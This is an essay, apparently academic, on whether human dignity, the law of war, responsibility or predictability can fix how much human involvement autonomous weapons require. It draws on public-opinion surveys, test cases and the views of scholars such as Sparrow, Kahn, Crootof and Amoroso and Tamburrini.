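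Haiden then asks whether such violence always signals disrespect. He imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to a piano concert. She does her job earnestly, but he thinks the newspaper has wronged the pianist. The pianist might still be pleased, because she is widely read and will help his career. The message sent by choosing her depends on which aspect of the act people focus on. Haiden concludes that killing by machine does not necessarily violate dignity, and that we first have to settle which acts express the concern that conscious beings deserve.

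The comparison is not quite fair to Sparrow, since the pianist himself benefits from the critic's fame. A soldier killed by a robot gains nothing from its accuracy, though other people may. He might have gained if the robot had been more likely than a human to capture him. But Haiden is right that an act can carry more than one message. He suggests that armies could count and evaluate deaths caused by autonomous weapons, and make the people who launch the weapons justify the decision. If these practices came to express respect, a society might accept class-level or even mission-level authorization.

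Haiden's diagnosis does not settle what level of human involvement is required either. He requires a conscious being to decide over the death but does not address how many people must deliberate. He thinks autonomous weapons are new because they involve decisions to kill that no human operator foresaw. That describes case (a) much better than case (b), where the commander approved attacks on soldiers exactly like the one who died.

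### What people say about autonomous weapons

If the threshold depends on shared attitudes, surveys are the obvious evidence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, May 2026) reports the broadest recent one. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 adult internet users online between late January and early March, 1,000 in each of nine countries.

The respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. In the other three, AI identified possible targets for future air strikes, suggested options for attack during combat, or controlled a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never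 decide about life and death without human control. The table gives the averages.

| Country | AI identifies targets | AI suggests attacks | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
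| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

People in every country liked the fully autonomous system least of the six uses, so they do care whether a human takes part. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Moving from AI that suggests attacks to AI that carries them out lowered the rating by 0.65 points in Germany and by only 0.22 in Taiwan. This is unease, well short of the general revulsion that Sparrow relies on.

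The last column seems to show a different pattern. Spanish respondents agreed strongly, at 6.09, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, but gave 4.87 to a system that destroys enemy units by itself. Perhaps some of them thought that whoever switched the system on kept control of it. If so, those respondents accept class-level authorization as human control. Or they may have agreed with the general principle and then forgotten it when they read about a defence system.

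Several features of the survey probably make the public look more permissive than it is. Jungherr and colleagues point out that their item describes a defensive system, and they expect an offensive one would have drawn more principled opposition. "Enemy units" could also mean vehicles. The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and people with stronger principled objections were more likely to give no rating at all. Jungherr and colleagues also advise some caution in comparing averages between countries.

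The survey cannot show where between mission and engagement people would place the threshold for human involvement. In the first two lethal uses, a human must act on what the AI proposes, and in the third no human intervenes. Respondents could not say whether they would feel differently if a commander had approved the kind of target, or only the operation. The results show a preference for "human" over "machine", but the questions about human involvement did not specify how carefully the human would look, so a 20-second approval would count as human.

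### Dignity or fear of error

If people oppose autonomous weapons because they expect the machines to make mistakes, Sparrow's argument loses its basis, since they are not claiming that killing the right people by machine is an insult.

The older polls do not separate the two reasons very well. In a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, on which Sparrow relied, 39% strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed weapons that choose targets and fire with no human in the loop, but she did not ask why. In a 2021 Human Rights Watch survey that did ask, about 61% of respondents opposed the weapons, and 66% of those opponents chose the answer that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. So roughly 40% of all respondents gave a moral reason. But that moral line could rest on something other than dignity, and respondents were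 not asked to imagine a weapon that made no mistakes.

Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf tested the reasons in an experiment. They gave 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a counterinsurgency operation with a UN mandate, in which a commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. The versions differed in details such as the risk that each drone would misidentify its target. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, the respondents were averse to the autonomous drone at first but quickly came to favour it when it was less likely to hit the wrong target. Explicitly mentioning the undignified nature of automated killing, or the commander's responsibility, made little difference.

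This is the best evidence that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend mainly on fear of error, but it is not conclusive. A reminder about dignity may have little effect on people who have already considered it, and the researchers did find limited evidence connecting concern about dignity with attitudes to the weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which introduces a newer experiment in several countries, warns that earlier experiments surveyed almost only Americans and often made the targets "terrorists", which may have raised approval artificially. This is a serious limitation for a dignity argument about ordinary soldiers.

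*Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022) came closer to the question of how much human involvement is required, because its experiments varied the weapon's autonomy. But every strike in its scenarios killed civilians, so the answers cannot show what people think of a weapon that kills only lawful targets.

The nine-country survey is consistent with both reasons. People who thought that AI benefits society were much more willing to accept the fully autonomous system, with a standardized coefficient of 0.74. Principled opposition to machines deciding about life and death was linked to lower acceptance, but more weakly, at −0.17 on the same scale. It had almost no connection with support for military AI as a whole. So some people do object on principle, and to autonomous weapons in particular, but confidence in the technology predicts people's answers far better. The survey did not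 specify how reliable the system was, so that confidence may partly reflect a belief that it would work.

This evidence separates the five cases only roughly. Cases (a), (b) and (e) all resemble the least popular survey item, since in each a machine finds and destroys enemy units by itself. The surveys give no reason to think that people would rank the cleared mission below the approved class. The convention against killing by machine may not extend to case (e), since even Rosert and Sauer set the Harpy aside.

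Case (c) resembles the more popular survey items, because a human decides after AI has proposed a target. Whether the public sees respect in it depends on what they know. An official report that an officer approved the strike would probably satisfy people, but a newspaper report that he spent 20 seconds on it might not, although the killing would be the same. No survey item describes case (d). Some people may think the officers who studied one man's file for days took his death seriously, while others may find a machine that hunts a named person for two weeks more sinister than one that attacks whoever crosses a line.

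## Whether the vagueness of dignity leaves no principled threshold

Dignity might require that someone weigh a person's death, that his killers treat him as a person rather than an object or a data pattern, that someone could have spared him, or that people not take the killing as a sign of contempt. The table shows how a strict form of each requirement applies to the five test cases.

| Case | Did someone weigh this person's death? | Did the killers treat him as a person? | Could someone have spared him? | Would the public see respect in it? |
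|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The cleared mission | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| (b) The approved class of persons | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| (c) The hurried approval | No | Hardly | Hardly | Probably, unless they hear about the 20 seconds |
| (d) The named person | Yes | Yes | Only until the launch | No survey has asked |
| (e) The radar and its crew | No | Disputed | No | Probably |

Case (d) best meets the requirements, although nobody approved the strike when it happened. In case (c), the only one in which a human approved the individual strike, the killing clearly meets none of the first three requirements. It meets the fourth only while people don't know how little the officer did. So more specific authorization does not reliably satisfy these readings better.

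The strict forms give the same answers for cases (a) and (b), so a commander who approved a class of targets has done no better than one who approved only a mission. Looser forms change the answers but draw the line in different places. A loose requirement to weigh deaths permits both cases, and a requirement that the killers have a reason they could give the victim probably does too. A loose requirement of mercy probably rules out (b) but may permit (a), depending on how the army would otherwise have attacked. One version, which requires that someone foresaw deaths of the kind that occurred, permits (b) but rules out (a).

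### The objection

Results as scattered as these support an objection to the whole attempt to get a threshold from dignity:

1. Dignity is vague.
2. The standard of meaningful human control rests on dignity.
3. So the standard has no principled threshold.

A threshold is principled if the reason for drawing the line in one place and not another comes from the principle behind the standard. A line that diplomats agreed on by bargaining might be useful, but it wouldn't be principled in this sense.

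Even people who sympathise with the dignity objection tend to accept that dignity is a vague concept. The lawyer Petra Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, cites Heyns's remark that dignity can be a "conversation stopper", because people read their own preferences into it. Amanda Sharkey quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who called dignity "a squishy, subjective notion".

The second premise has some support in diplomacy. *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (Lim, 2019) quotes a German statement to a 2014 UN meeting that called human control the foundation of humanitarian law and appealed to the rights to life and dignity. But people also defend human control as a way to keep attacks lawful, someone responsible or weapons predictable. If one of those reasons can determine how much human control is required, the standard has a principled threshold however vague dignity is.

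The argument also assumes that a vague principle cannot support a principled threshold. Whether that is true depends on what makes the principle vague, and people call an idea vague for at least four reasons.

### Four faults that "vague" can name

One fault a word can have is several rival meanings. Suppose one critic condemns the killing in case (c) because the officer never considered the man, and another accepts it because a human signed for it. They mean different things by dignity, but each has a usable principle. They can clear up the confusion by saying which meaning they intend, though they then have to argue about which one matters. Rival meanings would rule out a principled threshold only if they required different things and nobody had a good reason to prefer one of them.

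Someone could also demand that a killing satisfy all four readings. Case (d) would come close if officers could watch the weapon and call it back. This demand is coherent, but it would rule out most artillery fire, so it raises the same dilemma as requiring someone to weigh each death.

A second fault an idea can have is borderline cases. In *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics*, an essay first published in 2022, the philosopher Bernhard Koch imagines a rule under which ten minutes of suffering would not violate a dying soldier's dignity, an hour would, and the time in between would be a grey area. Koch thinks this may be close to how people ordinarily judge such things, but is of limited use in politics.

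The vagueness of dignity seems to leave room for a principled threshold. Officers who study a man's file for days have considered him, and an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male has not, though nobody can name the minute at which consideration begins. An army could still require ten minutes. Although choosing ten minutes over twelve would be arbitrary, there would be a principled reason not to choose ten seconds. Speed limits and the age of majority also draw lines through grey areas, and they serve their purposes.

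A third is dependence on context. How far a driver should stay behind the car in front depends on the speed and the state of the road, but there is an answer for each speed and each road. Likewise, a commander may need to know much more before launching a weapon over a town than over an empty desert. Perišić expects that states will never agree on one definition of meaningful human control and will define it by the type of weapon and how armies use it. That would rule out a treaty clause setting one level for every weapon, but each kind of use could still have its own threshold.

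The fourth fault, underdetermination, is much more serious. Two officers could agree that a human must consider each person's death, know everything about case (b), and still disagree about whether the commander did so. She spent a whole day thinking about the strip of land, the soldiers who might cross it and whether stopping them was worth their deaths, and the soldier who died matched her description exactly. One officer says that she considered his death when she considered the deaths of soldiers like him. The other says that she considered a description and never thought about him. No further fact would settle their disagreement, and neither of them misunderstands the word "consider".

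An army could pick one of these answers, as it could pick ten minutes. But this choice matters much more because it determines whether a whole category of weapons that search for people is allowed, so whoever makes it needs a reason, and the principle doesn't provide one. Perišić notices the same gap. She thinks people agree on a minimum core of dignity, the intrinsic worth of every human being, but still disagree about whether a particular act violates it.

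Koch's own proposal looks definite but leaves the required level of human involvement open. He holds that a killer should at least be aware that he is killing a human being. A machine without consciousness cannot be aware of this, and he writes that for it, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. But when a commander launches a weapon that later picks out a man and fires, Koch's principle doesn't settle whether the killer is the commander or the weapon. If it is the commander, she was aware in both case (a) and case (b) that human beings would die, so both meet the requirement. If it is the weapon, a human must decide to make the strike. Koch concedes that his argument relies on intuition and probably stands on shaky ground.

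The objection succeeds if dignity cannot determine which level of human involvement is required, or if nobody can justify choosing one of its rival meanings over another. It does not succeed merely because dignity has blurred edges and varies with circumstances. Dignity can sometimes determine the level, since in *Woodson* three judges relied on it to require a decision about each offender and not just about a class of crimes.

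### Would a clearer idea of dignity help?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, a well-known critic of the dignity objection, argues in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016) that dignity is "an essentially open concept" and that this explains its success in international politics. Since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, it has allowed fierce opponents to take a common position. Its content also grows as new threats appear, including technological ones. On this account, the openness of dignity helps people reach agreement, but an idea that suits everybody is unlikely to settle how much a human must do before a weapon fires.

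Birnbacher also complains that people inflate the term. As Sharkey reports, he objects when they apply it to the human species instead of to individuals, when they treat every immoral act as a violation of dignity, and when they use the word only to express an emotional reaction. He would tie it to a short, tentative list of basic rights:

- not to be severely humiliated and exposed to public contempt
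- to have a minimum of freedom to act and decide
- to receive help in severe need
- to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering
- not to be treated merely as a means to other people's ends.

By this list, autonomous weapons mainly threaten the dignity of civilians. Birnbacher thinks soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, while civilians usually cannot get away. The weapons would fill civilians with dread, because usually only one side has them, nobody can predict what they will do, and they are bad at telling civilians from combatants. This dread could be bad enough to violate dignity, somewhat as torture does. Sharkey adds that remotely controlled missiles and drones can cause the same dread.

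Birnbacher's account of dignity is fairly precise, but it still doesn't settle how much human authorization a strike requires, because dignity as he defines it has little to do with who approves strikes. A family living under a patrolling weapon cannot tell whether a distant officer approves each strike, so the officer's approval does nothing to reduce their fear. Shorter patrols, smaller areas and more predictable weapons would do more.

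Defenders of a threshold therefore have to dispute the content. Birnbacher argues that machines' inability to grasp the value of life is, in words Lim quotes, "a matter of indifference" to victims who might otherwise die in a raid by manned bombers. Lim also rejects the dignity argument, but he doubts that this point is decisive. He cites *The Truman Show*, in which a man doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. The man has no bad experiences because of it, yet the producers are using and perhaps humiliating him. If that is right, a person can be wronged without ever feeling it, and a victim's indifference doesn't settle whether he has a complaint. Birnbacher's remark about soldiers is also doubtful, since conscripts often cannot opt out. Perišić adds that soldiers who face machines are the weaker party and need protection for that reason.

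Sharkey is more sympathetic to the dignity objection than Birnbacher is. She thinks autonomous weapons offend against dignity, and that saying so makes a good rallying cry. But she advises against relying on dignity alone, partly because people disagree about what it means. Views of dignity vary between cultures and periods, and she notes that people on both sides of the debates about abortion and euthanasia appeal to it.

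When scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work on military AI, its president replied that the university would do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Sharkey asks what else he was ruling out. He might have meant all military research, any use of AI to replace meaningful human control, or only weapons that cannot obey the laws of war. His one specific example depends on "meaningful human control", which is no clearer than dignity.

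Sharkey recommends combining dignity with arguments about legal compliance, technical competence and global security, and she finds the arguments about what machines can't do the most convincing. Combining them is sensible for a campaign that has to persuade politicians, lawyers and engineers, who care about different things, but it doesn't help much with the threshold. If dignity alone can't settle which level of human involvement is required, the other arguments have to settle it.

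### Kahn's missing property

Sharkey's other reason for caution, that many weapons offend against dignity, is separate from vagueness. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, states this objection most precisely. He writes that people who want to ban autonomous weapons for the sake of dignity have struggled to agree on a property that all these weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. He doesn't claim to have shown that no such property exists, but the table contains no candidate. Failure to weigh a death isn't unique to autonomous weapons, because nobody weighs the deaths of most people whom artillery kills. It also isn't common to all autonomous weapons, because the officers in case (d) weighed a death that one of these weapons then caused.

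A ban on autonomous weapons needs a property that distinguishes them from other weapons, but a threshold for human involvement doesn't. A rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see applies to lorries as much as to sports cars, and that isn't a flaw in the rule. If dignity requires that someone be able to stop a strike, it restricts some ordinary missiles as well as autonomous weapons. Defenders of the dignity argument would then have to accept restrictions on weapons they hadn't objected to, and many won't want to.

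Kahn proposes that an action in a just war respects basic human dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from other people, does not target the others, and keeps incidental harm to them as low as possible. An autonomous weapon meets this standard if it behaves as a responsible combatant would. Kahn thought in 2022 that there were few if any situations in which anyone could count on such a weapon to do better than a well-trained, conscientious soldier.

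Kahn defends the standard with a thought experiment. An officer in a just war has to capture a position and can send either the only available soldiers, who would probably attack civilians, or advanced autonomous weapons, which would not. Kahn argues that dignity permits using the weapons, and he thinks dignity requires it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale attacks on the dignity of civilians. He extends the argument to a company of disciplined soldiers, if the weapons would tell combatants from civilians even more reliably than the soldiers would.

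This standard is clear enough to apply, and it makes the human's role after activation irrelevant. If the war is just and the killings are necessary, all five cases meet it, because the weapon in each attacks only combatants. So this is another definite account of dignity that does not produce the threshold critics of the weapons want.

But Kahn reaches this result by stipulating the standard, and he doesn't dismiss the worry that killing by machine expresses contempt. He illustrates it with a university that sends a robot into a derelict building to exterminate disease-carrying vermin. Few people would object, but many would if the targets were human beings. Kahn classes such contempt as a violation of "non-basic" dignity, which must give way when basic dignity is at stake. He admits he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically".

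The ranking settles the matter only when the machine would protect civilians better than the alternative. If the border strip in case (b) contains no civilians and the army could post a well-disciplined sentry there, no one's basic dignity depends on the choice, and nothing outweighs the complaint about contempt. Kahn accepts that if autonomous weapons express contempt, using them will often be wrong. He doesn't ask how much human involvement would remove the contempt, because he limits his argument to weapons without meaningful human control.

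### The charge of circularity

Another objection is that dignity and human control only explain each other. Killing by machine is said to violate dignity because no human controlled the killing, and the control required is said to be as much as dignity demands. Even if both claims are true, they don't establish how much a human must do unless something further is added.

The KAIST promise comes close to this, and definitions can make the problem worse. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) notes that campaigners for a ban have begun to define autonomous weapons as those that operate without meaningful human control. Under that definition, the claim that autonomous weapons violate dignity applies to every weapon below the threshold, wherever the threshold is, so the claim cannot help anyone find the threshold.

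In a related criticism, Lim argues that critics of autonomous weapons assume what they have to prove when they say that being killed by one is disrespectful and therefore wrong. They need an independent reason, and Lim considers the suggestion that only a being with emotions can grasp how serious killing is. He answers that soldiers in battle seldom have the time or composure for such feelings, and that fear can make them kill the wrong people. In 2007, an American helicopter gunner in Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people.

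Lim's demand for an independent reason is fair, and most readings of dignity are attempts to meet it. If dignity requires a chance of mercy, a person must be able to see who is about to die, have time to relent and be able to stop the weapon. These conditions don't refer to control, but they explain why a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't have enough of it. The reading that requires someone to weigh the death does the same, as does the one that requires a reason that someone could give the victim, although that one is mostly about the target profile.

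The reading based on public respect is more vulnerable to this objection. If people see respect wherever they believe a human was in control, the explanation is circular. The circularity is fairly harmless, because researchers can at least ask people what they count as control. But it means that the public's idea of control, whatever that is, sets the threshold.

### Clear cases and a floor

A threshold can be blurred and still have clear cases on either side. At one end, Crootof describes a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on as a rubber stamp and probably a scapegoat. At the other end, she puts a well-trained and well-informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does. Everyone in the debate could accept both judgments and still disagree about most of the cases in between.

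A principle can also set a minimum without specifying exactly how much is required. The rule of informed consent forbids surgeons to operate on patients without telling them, but it doesn't settle whether surgeons must mention every rare complication. For autonomous weapons, the minimum might be that some human foresaw and accepted that people of the kind the weapon kills would die.

Three readings of dignity support this floor for different reasons. One requires a human to weigh the deaths, and nobody can weigh deaths he never imagined. Another requires a human to have treated the target's description as a reason to kill, which no one did in case (a) if the software wrote the description that marked the engineers. The third requires that a commander be able to hold back out of mercy, which she can't do for people who never crossed her mind. Each reading also has a loose form that permits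 case (a), so their agreement isn't proof. But a critic who rejects the floor has to adopt the loosest form of all three.

The floor rules out mission-level authorization when the system works out for itself what kinds of people to kill, but it leaves open whether a human must approve each strike. Dignity would still give a principled answer to part of the question, contrary to the objection.

It is a modest part, however, because the floor rules out a kind of weapon that hardly exists yet and gives the least guidance on the weapons that armies already have.

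Above the floor, a clearer idea of dignity might not end the disagreement. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, denies that meaningful human control requires anyone to supervise the weapon while it operates. He argues that commanders can establish control by setting the parameters of use, limiting deployments and tying each deployment to a distinct human decision. Perišić holds that a human should always be in a position to approve or reject a targeting decision, even if a machine chose the target, because only this preserves moral agency. Wood's version allows case (b) as it stands and Perišić's does not, but their dispute is largely about what control is.

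### Leaving a standard loose on purpose

Crootof thinks the imprecision of "meaningful human control" may be its strength. She imagines three states that all endorse the phrase. One takes it to require a human's informed approval of every action by the weapon, another takes it to require a human who can veto those actions, and the third takes it to require only human programming. States find it easier to agree on a loose principle and work out later what it entails. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A loose standard is also easier to adapt to new technology. Cyber defence happens so fast that requiring a human to approve every action would be dangerous.

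The laws of war already contain rules that clearly exclude some weapons, clearly allow others, and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. Examples are the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Crootof expects that state practice would gradually make meaningful human control more definite too.

Crootof's floor is existing targeting law: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. She argues that states should reject any definition of meaningful human control that puts control first even when this increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. For example, a commander might choose between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a pilot on board. The munition is often better for both sides, even if nobody can call it back, because it keeps the attacker's troops at a distance and its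 accuracy reduces the force they need. Her floor therefore sets a minimum of protection for people, which limits how much human control anyone may demand but does not set the least that a human must do.

This puts Crootof at odds with the stronger defenders of dignity. If control matters only because it reduces harm, it should give way whenever it increases harm. But Saxon, for example, wants people to keep making decisions to kill even if more people die as a result. Crootof bases her floor on the opposite view without arguing about dignity, so people who agree with Saxon won't accept it as neutral.

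Her own evidence also suggests that practice may fail to settle the middle cases. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate by nature, the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The general rule could not settle that dispute, so the states that wanted the mines banned had to write a separate treaty. Little has been settled over time for autonomous weapons so far, either. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, wrote in April that a dozen years of international efforts to regulate them had traced "a series of widening circles".

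European data protection law is a more encouraging precedent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly, as the refusal of a loan does. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. A bank might try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk approve whatever the computer proposed. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. It has to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision, and who considers all the relevant data.

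In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a person's credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to deal with that person. An organisation therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having a human make the final decision.

These tests give a clear result in case (c). The officer had the authority to refuse, but he looked at one detail and ignored the rest of the data, so his approval was a token gesture. If he also drew strongly on the program's proposal, the program in effect made the decision. Regulators and judges developed these tests in a few years from one vague word, without first agreeing on a theory of dignity.

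One of the comparison's two weak points is that data protection law develops through complaints. A customer who is refused a loan can go to a regulator or a court, and can often demand that a person review the decision. The man in case (c) can do neither, and armies seldom publish records that show how an officer reached a decision.

The other matters more for the threshold. The regulation covers each significant decision about each individual, so lawmakers had already chosen something like engagement-level authorization before anyone asked what counts as real human involvement. The guidelines and the Court explained how to tell a real decision about a person from a token one, but they did not need to ask whether one careful decision about a whole class of people would have been enough.

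## Whether law, responsibility and predictability can fix the level instead

The objection that meaningful human control has no principled threshold depends on treating dignity as the basis of the standard. There are other reasons to want human control, and Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that each calls for it at a different point in the process. If the purpose is to protect the victim's dignity, she thinks most accounts require a human to be the final link before the death, though the readings of dignity examined so far support that less than she thinks. If the purpose is safety, the human belongs wherever tests show that a human prevents most mistakes, which may be far from the strike. If the purpose is to have someone responsible, an institution has more freedom and may even assign control arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is clear.

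Davidovic lists two further purposes. One is to let people understand and challenge decisions about them, which an enemy soldier never gets to do. The other is to preserve trust in an institution. The mere appearance of control may be enough for that, so even an officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds could serve this purpose.

The second premise of the objection is therefore false as stated. But a threshold still needs a basis, and the likeliest ones apart from dignity are the law of war, responsibility and predictability. We can test each by asking what level of authorization it implies and whether the cleared mission (a), the approved class of persons (b) and the hurried approval (c) meet that level.

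### Judgements that the law leaves to people

The law of war imposes its duties on people. The ICRC wrote in March 2026 that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to a machine. The facts can also change, as when a family drives into an area an hour after an officer has found it empty. So on legal grounds, a human must have judged the killing lawful using information that still holds when the weapon fires.

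*So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, a legal article, accepts that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, but describes where it must come as unsettled. McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, offers a more usable test, under which the responsible people need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change. McFarland adds that it is harder to quantify how much is enough.

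On this test, the level of human involvement required depends on where the weapon is used. Over an empty desert, a commander may know in the morning everything that will matter legally by the evening, so she can approve a class of targets and leave the rest to the weapon. Over a town she can't know this in advance, so someone has to check each strike, or at least watch and be able to stop it. Mission-level authorization fails almost everywhere if the system defines its own types of target, because nobody can judge whether it is lawful to attack a type of target they haven't thought of.

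In case (a), the bridge's location and use determined whether it was a lawful target, and no human considered them. Case (b) passes if the strip is closed to civilians and the weapon recognises surrender. In case (c), a human decided moments before the strike, but a longer look was feasible unless the matter was urgent. If analysts had already verified the man's status, the officer's brief check might be enough. If nobody had, the strike probably breached the duty of precautions even though the program was right.

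This ground is weaker if the weapon is infallible. Soldiers already trust rangefinders, and a commander who relied on an instrument that was always right would seem to have done everything feasible. The best reason to still require a human is the rule of proportionality. No instrument measures whether harm to civilians is "excessive", and the law leaves the question to the discretion of a reasonable military commander, so it isn't clear what an infallible machine would be getting right. But this reason applies only where civilians may be harmed. In all three cases only combatants are at risk, so there is no civilian harm to weigh.

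### Someone who can answer for the death

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher of science, explain how an attack by an autonomous weapon could leave nobody criminally responsible, even if the same act by a human soldier would have been a war crime. International criminal law requires intent or knowledge. Suppose that the weapon attacks a school because of a bizarre error in its perception. The commander neither wanted nor expected the attack, and the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each point to their limited part in the decision. Nobody may have had the state of mind that a conviction requires.

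The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks that conscientious commanders can close this gap by using the weapon only where it can distinguish the people it may kill from those it may not. A commander who used it elsewhere would be to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she would need to know a great deal. They adopt Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and wouldn't occur if she didn't. To be confident that she has this control, she has to be confident that the battlefield resembles her picture of it, and she can be less confident of that as the battlefield becomes more crowded and changeable. For example, after she has launched a Harpy against radars in open country, the enemy may drive one of the radars up to a hospital.

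A state could promise to pay for whatever its weapons destroy, whoever was at fault, but Amoroso and Tamburrini don't accept this as a substitute for criminal responsibility. Compensation repairs damage but doesn't establish that a particular person did wrong, as a criminal trial does. Davidovic thinks strict liability, under which an owner is liable without being at fault, might be enough for some legal purposes. On that view, the level of authorization would hardly matter. If the aim is to be able to convict someone, authorization needs to be only specific enough that somebody can foresee deaths of the kind that occur. That normally means class-level authorization in a place the commander understands.

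In case (b) the commander is clearly answerable, since the man who died matched the description she approved. In case (a) she is answerable for launching the drones, but she could honestly say she never expected them to target engineers. Responsibility in case (c) may be less clear than the name on the form makes it look. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes sane and decent soldiers who have lost the awareness and ability to act that responsibility requires because their role in a decision system has shrunk. She calls them "cooked" apples, as distinct from bad ones. If an army tells an officer to clear a target every 20 seconds, whoever set that pace is probably the one who should be held responsible.

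But none of the three deaths is a crime, so nobody needs to be punishable for them. One could still insist that somebody must answer for a lawful killing by being able to explain to the man's family why he died. No court demands this of soldiers. The demand resembles a reading of dignity already considered, which requires killers to have a reason they could give to the person they kill.

### Foreseeing and limiting the effects

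A third ground is that nobody should use force whose effects they can't foresee and limit. SIPRI (2020) describes the worry that autonomy increases the distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares two archers. The expert waits for a lull in the wind before shooting and controls where the arrow goes, while the novice shoots rashly and may hit the target only by luck. Even the expert's control depends on how long the arrow is in the air and what could happen to it on the way.

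An example with invented numbers shows how this could set a limit. Suppose vehicles unknown to the commander enter a search area at random, one an hour on average. If the weapon searches for ten minutes, there is an 85% chance that none arrives. If it searches for nine hours, as a Harpy NG can, the chance that none arrives is about 1 in 8,000. An army that accepted at most a 5% chance of an unknown arrival could let the weapon search for about three minutes. Somebody still has to choose the 5%, but the time limit then follows from how often vehicles arrive.

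Predictability does, however, limit the area and duration of the search and the kinds of target. It requires a human to approve each strike only where nothing else keeps the effects within bounds. Case (a) fails this test because the commander couldn't have foreseen who would die. Case (b) passes because the search was confined to a closed strip and a single night. Case (c) passes easily, since the officer knew exactly whom the strike would hit, however little he thought about it.

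The places where class-level authorization is easy to justify may also become less typical. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS* (autonomous weapon systems), expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and surroundings.

The argument from predictability still has some force against a weapon that never breaks the law, because the commander wouldn't know which lawful strikes it would make. It might destroy a bridge that her own army needed the next day, or kill an officer who was secretly negotiating a surrender. These risks give the attacker good reasons, for its own sake, to keep a human informed and able to intervene, but they don't give the soldiers on the other side any claim to that involvement.

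### Three roles for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini combine law, responsibility and dignity in one model. They hold that human control is meaningful only if it always fulfils three roles.

As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing excessive damage. In tests, image-recognition software has mistaken a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle, which no person would do. So even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, a human might still catch some of its mistakes. For example, if a weapon picks a wrong target in 10 of every 1,000 strikes, and a human who must approve each strike notices half of these errors, the rate falls to five in 1,000. If the human trusts the machine too much and notices only a tenth of them, the rate falls only to nine in 1,000, which hardly justifies the delay.

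Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the human as an *accountability attractor*, who keeps criminal responsibility possible, and as a *moral agency enactor*, who ensures that decisions about people's lives, bodies and property are not left to something that isn't a moral agent. They derive the second role from dignity, and it explicitly protects combatants as well as civilians. They reject Burri's comparison of a robot running its program to a lion hunting its prey, neither of which she considers disrespectful. They think she reduces the decision to take a life to checking whether the target is legitimate.

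They don't think any single level of control can fulfil all three roles everywhere. Under the Dutch approach, control at the planning stage is enough, which is too lax where civilians may appear. A ban on all autonomy would prohibit systems such as the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which shoot down incoming missiles and shells and have caused little controversy. A rule requiring only a supervisor with a veto suits those systems, but applying it to attacks would encourage ever faster weapons, until the supervisor's control was an illusion.

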